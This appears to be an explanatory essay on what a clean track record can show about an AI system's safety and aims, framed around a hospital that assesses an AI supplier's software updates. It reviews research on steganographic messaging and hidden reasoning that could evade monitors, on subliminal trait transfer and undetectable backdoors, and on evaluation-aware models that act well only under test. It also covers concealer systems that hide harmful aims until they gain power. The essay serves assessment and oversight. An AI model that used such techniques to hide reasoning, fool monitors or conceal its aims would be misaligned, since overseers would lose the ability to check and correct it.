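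This method can work even when the relative entropy is zero, because it doesn't depend on how the text looks. It may also catch messages that survive rewording, which Anwar and colleagues say an earlier test by Anthropic misses. But the result depends on the sentinel and the task. If the receiver is simply better at the task than the sentinel, a difficult but innocent text could help the receiver more and produce a gap. And a text that reveals a password won't help anyone solve arithmetic problems, so an auditor who tests only arithmetic will find no gap.

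The hospital could compare how two AI systems perform after reading an update, but it could not make that comparison for a recipient outside the building whom it doesn't know about.

### What models can hide

Current AI models can hide messages much more easily than they can hide their thinking. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared three abilities:

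- Steganographic messaging: the model hides a message that someone has given it in ordinary-looking text.
- Encoded reasoning: the model works through a problem in a form that people can't read, without trying to look innocent.
- Steganographic reasoning: the model works through one problem inside text that appears to be about something else.

A model capable of steganographic reasoning could hide a harmful plan from the monitors that read its written reasoning.

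Given only instructions and a few examples, some leading models accurately hid messages in text that an AI monitor did not flag as suspicious. On most tasks, none could use hidden text to reason. They got the first few steps of the hidden calculation right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the early steps internally and just wrote them down, whereas real hidden reasoning requires a model to read its own hidden notes and continue from them.

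In training, too, models learned to hide messages more easily than to do hidden reasoning. When the researchers rewarded a mid-sized model for success, it learned to hide messages with near-perfect accuracy within about 100 training steps. On hidden reasoning, its accuracy was only 69 per cent after 760 steps, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training on worked examples was more successful, but hidden reasoning still took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as hiding messages, and some models never learned it for some tasks.

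The exception was a packing puzzle whose answer contains many arbitrary choices. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 managed hidden reasoning on this task without training. It answered 92 per cent of the hidden problems correctly, compared with 46 per cent when it had no room to work them out. The mid-sized model learned to do it in about 20 training steps. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, that model failed, but a much larger one succeeded within 30 steps. So whether a model can hide its reasoning can depend on how much freedom the visible task allows, and an assessor should worry more about long outputs full of arbitrary decisions than about short ones in a fixed format.

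These tests measured what models can learn to do when researchers ask for it or reward it. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a released model. On the other hand, only one AI model judged whether the texts looked suspicious, and a model that failed after limited training might succeed with more.

### Subliminal learning

Information can also pass between models without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires another's traits by training on outputs that have nothing to do with those traits. The journal *Nature* published their work in 2026. The basic experiment has four steps:

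1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

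The student often names the teacher's animal. Almost any number is a valid continuation, so each one gives the teacher nearly 10 bits of freedom, and a filter for words about animals finds nothing to remove.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, their model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in 50.4 per cent in the best standard setting. Training had no effect for dolphins, and another model, Llama 3.1, did not pick up any preferences.

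Nief and colleagues also conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. The effect depended on LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. It was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also largely disappeared when the student's standard opening instructions differed between training and testing.

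Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. While a model processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. The instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list, called a steering vector, to that activity. This changes what the teacher says about animals and, slightly, which numbers it tends to write. A student learns to imitate those number choices by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists of numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

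The signal is concentrated in a few parts of the text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each small piece of text was with and without the teacher's preference for owls. On average, five pieces in each sequence accounted for about 67 per cent of the total difference. A checker who knew which pieces these were might remove them, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with a version that lacks the trait.

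The explanation by Blank and colleagues also accounts for the main condition on the effect, which is that the teacher and student share a base model. The link between cats and certain numbers is an accident of one model's weights, so another model would need a different vector. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary.

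Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't strictly necessary, but that without it the effect of number lists is usually far weaker. They trained many small models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and others on numbers from teachers without one. They then counted how many students favoured the animal more than every student in the comparison group did:

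| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

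The gain is the increase in the probability that the model names the animal, and the typical value is the median. The strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the students' general language ability, so the figures may not reflect commercial development.

Tang and colleagues also disagree with Nief and colleagues about the training method, because Tang's team observed transfer when training all the weights of a small model. The two teams used different models, so both results could be right. The remaining dispute is about how often the effect will occur in practice, not whether it exists.

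Another of their experiments shows how simple the signal can be. They generated new lists at random, keeping only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of small models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. A checker who knew the normal frequencies could notice a change, but could not tell from the frequencies alone that it had to do with owls.

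The student may also pick up more than the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours in pairs of models with the same base, and found that related preferences rose together. A related preference often rose more than the one the teacher had, so an auditor who asks only about the teacher's preference might miss the largest change.

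This matters to the hospital if the supplier trains the next version of its system on the 3,000 accepted updates. Developers often train models on outputs that have passed a check. Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism in computer code as in number lists, and transfer is strongest when the two models share a base, as the old and new versions probably would. Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and the replications used 10,000 lists, more than the hospital's 3,000 updates. But if the old system has an unwanted trait, the hospital's tests and review would not remove it from the training data, because they reject only updates that break a requirement. The supplier could reduce the risk by starting the new version from a different base model.

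## What a clean record says about future outputs

The supplier's third claim is that future updates will be harmless. The evidence is a *clean record*, a run of past outputs that all passed the check. Suppose the check missed nothing and none of the 3,000 updates hurt anyone. The hospital can then calculate how often later updates might still do harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose every update has the same probability p of being harmful, whatever happened with the others. The probability that n updates in a row are all harmless is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 harmless updates in a row would be about one in 12 trillion, so the hospital can rule out that value of p. If p were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 74 per cent, so the hospital can't rule that value out.

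Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that would give such a clean record only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n updates have all been clean, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harmful updates is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean updates, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A hospital that installs 10,000 updates a year could still get about 10 harmful ones a year. To show that fewer than one update in a million is harmful, it would need about 3 million clean updates, which would take 300 years.

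The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 clean updates are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 10,000. The bound covers only harm that somebody would have noticed. If reviewers miss 60 per cent of hard-to-spot flaws and nothing else reveals them, the bound on the rate of such flaws rises from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent.

### Software that must almost never fail

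Aviation engineers faced this problem long before it arose for AI systems. US aviation guidance set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours for certain aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

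Testing cannot establish a rate that low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

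Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side and asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run without failure. They found that after t clean hours, the chance of another s clean hours is

t/(t + s)

The chance of another t hours without failure is therefore only 50 per cent. Counting updates instead of hours gives almost the same formula. After 3,000 clean updates, the hospital's chance of getting through a year of 10,000 updates without a harmful one is about 3,000/13,000, or 23 per cent.

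Neither paper claims that extremely reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year. Nobody could have known this in advance, they argue, because the evidence comes only from very long use. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, contains a similar warning about testing.

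Having several systems do the same job and taking a majority vote could reduce the testing needed to show that failures are rare, if the systems were known to fail independently. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are unrelated, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Butler and Finelli conclude that nobody can assume independence, and that confirming it for such rare failures would take as much testing as the voting was meant to avoid.

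Tasks where each test is quick are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received only one input a month in real use, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for the aviation target. But a person or a computer also has to check each answer. A computer can check millions of factoring answers overnight. If the hospital's reviewer spends an hour on each update, checking 3 million updates would take about 1,500 working years.

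### Reasons to trust the design

Airliners do fly safely, so regulators must have some source of confidence besides test results. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first study how a system works and how it was built, until they have good reason to believe it has no faults. They then combine this belief with the test results using *conservative Bayesian inference*. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and it runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about another 10n hours without a failure.

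Suppose the hospital had grounds for being 95 per cent confident that the AI system never writes a harmful update. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, it writes them at some unknown rate p. After n clean updates, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)^(n+m)) / (0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)^n)

The method is conservative because it uses whichever p makes the chance of a clean year smallest. A very high p would already have produced a harmful output, and a very low one would be unlikely to produce one in the coming year. For n = 3,000 and m = 10,000, the worst value is roughly 1 in 7,000, and the chance of a clean year is still over 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent without the prior confidence.

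The hospital would have been 95 per cent confident before seeing any updates, so most of that 97 per cent comes from its prior confidence. The record mainly rules out a system that often does harm. The chance that the first update would be harmful could have been as high as 5 per cent. After 3,000 clean updates, the chance that the next one is harmful is at most about 6 in a million.

The argument then depends on the evidence for the 95 per cent. That evidence could be the success of earlier systems built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n such systems have all succeeded, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 per cent would take 18 successes, and someone would first have to establish that all 18 systems were free of faults. The new system would also have to resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces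 of software are.

The other source is an understanding of the design, which aircraft engineers rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that neural networks offer no such support, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment. This is a serious problem for the argument that nobody needs to understand the system, because understanding is what makes a clean record of modest length persuasive. Without it, a hospital can conclude only what the rule of three allows.

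Bloomfield and Rushby also describe building confidence gradually, which they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type flies relatively few hours in its first year, perhaps 100,000, so its makers need confidence only for those hours. With the tenfold gain from prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Each clean year then supports a larger fleet in the next. The hospital could start with one ward. But Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, accepts bootstrapping only when it starts from justified confidence in the design, not when it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone.

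### When the next updates differ from the last

Even the bound of 0.1 per cent is too optimistic if the coming updates differ from the past ones in ways that affect the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the setting in which it is used. The same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use the failure rate at one site to calculate the rate at the other.

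The hospital's first 3,000 updates might mostly have changed screens and reports. If the next ones change how pumps deliver drugs into patients' veins, the old record provides little evidence about them. Some kinds of work may also be rare within the record. If only 30 of the 3,000 updates dealt with children's doses, the rule of three gives a bound of about 10 per cent for updates of that kind. This problem will come up more often with general AI systems than with an autopilot, because people value general AI systems for their ability to take on new kinds of work.

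The rule of three also counts every update as a separate trial. Suppose the 3,000 updates belong to 60 projects of 50 updates each, and the system's serious mistakes come from misunderstanding a whole project, such as assuming the database stores weights in pounds. All 50 updates in a project would then be right or wrong together. The hospital would have 60 trials instead of 3,000, and the bound would be about 5 per cent.

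Failures can also spread from one agent to another. In the Hugging Face breach, more than half of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages. If each had decided alone, with a 1 per cent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. An accurate estimate of how often a single agent misbehaves can therefore fail to predict how many will misbehave at once.

Changes to the system also limit what a clean record can show. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so engineers who need high confidence have to watch the repaired version for a long time. If the supplier replaces its AI model every four months, each version writes about 3,300 of the hospital's updates. The bound for any one version then can't fall much below 0.1 per cent, however long the hospital stays with the supplier.

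Restarting the count with each version may be too strict. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of aircraft considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. The comparison with aircraft is strongest when a programmer corrects one known fault and changes nothing else. But retraining a neural network can change billions of weights at once, and it is hard to predict which of its earlier behaviors will remain.

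### Undetectable backdoors

A system may also behave differently under a condition that has not yet come up. It might write sound updates until a request mentions a certain drug company, or it might be careful only when it detects signs of a test. If the condition turns up at random, the rule of three allows for it, because a condition that affects one update in 10,000 just makes p small. The rule fails if the condition depends on a date that has not arrived, or if somebody can trigger it on purpose.

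In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved how well someone could hide such a condition in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get whatever decision it wants by changing any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. It could then sell approvals to customers.

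The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two huge primes seems to be one. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved it. If they exist, then for every training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Without the secret key that activates the backdoor, such a tester cannot find a single input on which the classifier differs from an honestly trained one.

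A clean record is therefore no evidence against such a backdoor, because the bank would see the same good results with or without it. If the bank first put the chance of a backdoor at 1 per cent, it should still put it at 1 per cent after 3 million correct decisions.

This theorem applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs, and someone who read the classifier's code might notice the extra mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second result for testers who can also see every weight and all the training data. It covers one method of training a simple network and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Neither result shows that any large language model has a backdoor, or that one could arise without a dishonest trainer. But the hospital's 3,000 good updates do not rule out a backdoor planted by its supplier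 or by someone who broke into the supplier's computers.

A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), identifies a limit on attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the bad behaviour. The model has to learn the hidden rule behind these labels from the examples, so a defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

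Kaneko's result doesn't rule out the attackers in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, because they can use other methods. The result also assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a hospital with a spotless record has none.

### Forecasting from near misses

Researchers can sometimes learn more from the same number of trials by measuring how likely a bad output is, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might answer it on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each request in a small sample would produce the bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. It then used the highest probabilities in the sample to predict the highest one in a much larger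 set of requests.

The forecast extends a trend among the requests most likely to produce the behaviour. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the worst 1 in 100 have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing it, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold step, it will be about 2.7 for the worst 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst 1 in 100,000, which are chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem without seeing a bad answer. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample.

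The method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful output on the worst of 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sample sizes and models in the main test of worst-case requests, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they can persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

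Small risks add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

This improves on the rule of three, and the hospital's supplier could try something similar by having the system write the same update hundreds of times and counting the harmful versions. But that would require a fast, inexpensive check for harm. Jones and colleagues could often directly calculate how likely the model was to write a particular sentence or keyword, but no such shortcut exists for a subtle flaw in a dosing program.

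Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets at most 1,000 times as large as the sample, and both sets contained the same kind of requests. They did not study what happens when users start asking for different things. The forecast also extends a trend from the sample, so it cannot predict behaviour unrelated to that trend. For example, a backdoor triggered only by one secret phrase produces no near misses among ordinary requests.

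### When single failures are tolerable

The hospital may not need a forecast if it can tolerate occasional failures. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over a long period. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

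Changes in the work are then much less of a problem. If the hospital starts asking for a new kind of report, the system may do badly for a few weeks. The staff reject the bad reports, the supplier retrains the system on them, and it improves. Nobody has to predict how the system will handle new kinds of work, and its past record hardly matters, because safety comes from continuing to check and correct its outputs.

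Christiano gives this a mathematical form. Let T be the number of decisions, let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes account of a mistake. The goal is that the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

Suppose a bad report costs at most £100 and the system writes 50 reports before the supplier can correct it. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit on the total loss is £500,000 after 10,000 reports, or £50 per report, and £5 million after a million reports, or £5 per report. This limit keeps growing, but the average loss per report shrinks towards zero.

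Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind when the training problem is convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, but he has no proof. The argument also assumes that the checkers can tell good decisions from bad ones. If they approve flawed reports, retraining teaches the system to write more of them.

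He also warns that a situation can get worse in thousands of small steps that nobody understands, even if no single decision does much damage. An AI system might make the pharmacy's records slightly harder to follow with every update, until the staff can no longer manage without it. Each update would be low-stakes and reversible on its own, but by the time anyone objected, the hospital might be unable to reverse them all.

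### One irreversible action

Christiano's limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. A single irreversible action can make ρ enormous. If an update changes a dose limit and a patient dies, the supplier can quickly retrain the system, but later good updates will not make up for the death.

An action can also do damage by increasing k. Suppose an update switches off the log that staff use to find mistakes. The immediate harm may be slight, but staff no longer correct mistakes within 50 decisions, and may never correct them. This is why Christiano requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training process quickly or seize control of resources. If a system could do either, its mistakes would no longer be tolerable.

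When harm is irreversible, the hospital has to care about the chance of even one failure. The clean record is consistent with a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 that any given update causes an irreversible disaster. At that rate, at least one disaster would be almost certain in a year of 10,000 updates. To keep the yearly chance to about 1 per cent, the chance per update has to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that from the record alone would again take 3 million clean updates.

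Engineers have often dealt with this by designing systems so that safety does not depend on one very reliable program. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate protective systems. Similarly, the hospital could keep its dose limits in a small conventional program that the AI system cannot change, store backups that it cannot reach, and try each update on one ward first.

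Such measures turn some high-stakes updates into low-stakes ones, but they don't work for every kind of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for recovery when some failures are acceptable, but say this approach does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible or otherwise of great consequence to society. Someone also has to recognise which updates could do such harm before the hospital installs them, but the flaw that removes a safeguard may look like a routine change to a log file.

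## What a clean record says about the system's aims

The supplier's fourth claim is that the system has no harmful aims. An aim here is an outcome that the system's choices keep promoting in different situations, whether or not the system is conscious. We would expect a clean record both from a system with good aims and from a concealer, meaning a system that behaves well while people check its work but would do harm if they stopped. The record supports the supplier's claim only if a concealer was less likely to produce it than a system with good aims.

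### Bayes' rule and 3,000 clean updates

Suppose the hospital's assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the system has good aims and gives the other 10 per cent to its being a concealer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concealer after seeing the record is

(0.1 × c) / (0.1 × c + 0.9 × g)

where c is the probability that a concealer produces such a record and g is the probability that a system with good aims does. If both are certain to produce it, c and g are both 1 and the result is 0.1. The suspicion stays at 10 per cent, however long the record is.

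If a concealer slips once in 10,000 updates and the hospital notices every slip, c is 0.9999^3000, or about 0.74, and the suspicion falls to about 7.6 per cent. Getting it down to 1 per cent would take about 24,000 clean updates, more than two years of work at this hospital.

These figures assume that a system with good aims never makes a harmful mistake. If it makes one such mistake in every 10,000 updates, as often as the concealer slips, c equals g again and the suspicion goes back to 10 per cent. If the concealer never errs but the system with good aims still errs once in every 10,000 updates, the clean record raises the suspicion to about 13 per cent.

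A single bad update can be stronger evidence than thousands of good ones. If the reviewers found a flaw that an honest system would almost never introduce, the assessor should become nearly certain that something was wrong with the system's aims. A flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake would be much weaker evidence.

The starting figure of 10 per cent must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the supplier trained the system. If c equals g, two assessors who start at 1 per cent and 30 per cent will disagree just as much after the 3,000 updates as before.

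### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats inferring a system's aims from its behaviour as a question of *identifiability*, which is whether the available observations could single out one hypothesis about the system. A hypothesis here covers how the system would respond in every possible situation. An *evaluation regime* is a fixed way of testing, such as a benchmark or the hospital's tests and review. Because testing must end, a regime covers only a finite set of the exchanges people could have with the system.

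*Evaluation awareness* is behaviour that depends on signs of being tested. Santos-Grueiro defines it using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let E be the regime and Z a sign that the system can observe, such as an obviously invented patient name. The system is evaluation-aware if its responses depend on some Z for which

I(Z; E) > 0

so that the sign carries at least a little information about the testing. For example, suppose that half of all requests are tests, and that invented names appear in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real requests. Someone who guesses from the name will be right 90 per cent of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The system doesn't have to understand what a test is.

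The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in a finite set of exchanges.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the system's behaviour depends on signs of a test.
3. Two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested exchange and different behaviour somewhere else.

Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can distinguish the two hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro proves this by calculating the probability of a test record as the probability of the evaluator's questions times the probability of the system's responses, averaged over the signs that the system might see. If both hypotheses give the responses the same probabilities, they also give every record the same probability, so c always equals g. Hypotheses that match in this way form an *indistinguishability set*. A passed test can show that the true hypothesis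 is in the set, but not which one it is.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because tests cannot separate two hypotheses that agree about everything the tests could reveal. A system could meet this assumption without evaluation awareness, by behaving differently on some input that nobody tried. Evaluation awareness matters because it explains why more tests of the same kind might not help. Each new test would contain the same signs that it is a test. The theorem also does not establish how likely the rival hypothesis is, so an assessor who has good reason to put it at one in a million can keep that figure after reading the proof.

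Santos-Grueiro states that behavioural tests remain informative. They reveal failures and screen out incompetent systems, and good results are necessary but not sufficient evidence of good aims. Santos-Grueiro also does not claim that good behaviour is a sign of deception.

### When the signs of a test are weak

The paper also limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let V be the largest difference in how often the system does any particular thing in the two settings, and let I be the mutual information between the sign and the setting. If tests and real use are equally common, then

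V ≤ √(2 × I)

with I in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. Suppose the hospital makes its tests more realistic, so that invented names appear in 55 per cent of tests and 45 per cent of real requests. I falls to about 0.005, and V can be at most about 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

Ten points would still be a lot of harm, but a system relying on such a weak sign could not keep its record clean. If it did harm whenever it saw an ordinary name, it would also do harm in 45 per cent of the tests. To pass thousands of tests and then often do harm, a system needs a sign that is almost always present in tests and often absent afterwards. Realistic tests therefore make a clean record better evidence about aims, even if they still contain some information that distinguishes them from real use.

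### Agents and a language model with two policies

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in later use. One agent avoids the lava whatever it sees, while the other takes the safe path if there are plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut if there are few. In 100,000 test runs each, the agents fail 0.009 and 0.008 per cent of the time, respectively. In later use, the careful agent fails 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48.381 per cent.

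The paper also describes an agent that has no second purpose but has learned to steer by the guardrails, and falls in when they are missing. Its test results would look much the same. So if a system passes its tests and then fails in use, the assessor can't conclude that it had a harmful aim. The choice of tests also matters, because a tester who took the guardrails away for a few runs of the simulation would have exposed both faulty agents.

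To show that a real language model can learn such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one from Meta's Llama family on about 1,500 examples. The model had to output one harmless label when told in its opening instructions that it was being evaluated, and another when told it was in ordinary use. It gave the intended label every time on new questions. Someone who tested it only with the evaluation instructions would have seen perfect behaviour and no sign that it acted differently in ordinary use.

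The switch was fragile, however. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the opening instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two-thirds. It never gave the label for ordinary use in response to any of the 1,440 reworded evaluation instructions, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd without learning what the model did outside tests. The experiment proves that such models can exist, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces one, because Santos-Grueiro taught the switch directly.

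### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Long before anyone worried about evaluation awareness, researchers had found a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the behaviour as a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one, and warned that there can be a great many. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, in which every reward is zero, so all policies are equally good and any behaviour is consistent with the reward function.

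Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by the widest margin. They also favoured rewards that are zero in most situations. Both are sensible rules of thumb, but they reflect which goals the researcher prefers and add no evidence about the agent.

Watching the agent in more situations can help identify its goals if the researcher knows how it turns goals into actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that usually take the better action but act with some randomness. If such an agent pursues the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards, an observer can work out the reward.

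In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divided the explanation of an agent's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into a policy, including any mistakes it makes. They considered an observer who knows the agent's whole policy π, in every possible situation, but knows neither R nor p. The observer looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π.

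For a system that writes careful pharmacy updates, the possible explanations include these:

- It wants patients to do well and chooses good ways to achieve that.
- It wants patients to come to harm and always chooses the worst way to achieve that.
- It wants nothing and writes careful updates anyway.
- It wants only to write exactly the updates that it writes.

All four explanations predict the same updates forever. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't choose between them by preferring the simplest. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and planner. Turning the first explanation into the second only requires reversing both the goal and the planner, which adds very little to the program. Explanations like the last two are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, less formally, that the explanation people would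 call reasonable is longer, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences. People often agree about what other people want, so the two concluded that people must share assumptions about rational behaviour that they didn't learn by observation. The obvious assumption for the hospital is that its system is competent. This rules out a system that aims to cause harm but always fails, which would in any case be harmless until the supplier improved its planning without changing its goal. But it doesn't rule out a concealer, because behaving well under review is a competent way to pursue a harmful aim.

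### Arvan and Yudkowsky on waiting for power

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that nobody can tell from an AI system's behavior which aims it has learned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. The first is to tell people the truth, and the second is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything observed before that moment fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument also works with a later one. Arvan concludes that safety testing can give only an illusion of success, because infinitely many bad rules fit the same observations as any good one.

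The argument resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. In the puzzle, a stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the emeralds not examined by that date to be blue.

Even if infinitely many hypotheses of later betrayal fit a system's clean record, their total probability can be small. An assessor could give a probability of 0.05 per cent to a betrayal in the first year, 0.025 per cent to one in the second, and half the previous year's figure in each later year. These add up to 0.1 per cent. The existence of rival hypotheses doesn't by itself rule out confidence in the system, just as it doesn't rule out confidence that a bridge will stand next week.

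Arvan's example is also more troubling than the emeralds because a system with harmful goals would have a good motive for hiding them until it was powerful enough to achieve them, whereas emeralds have no motive for turning blue. He also points out that no safety test has shown how a language model behaves with real power over humanity, because no model has had such power. Researchers can only simulate it and hope that a model would behave the same way if the power were real.

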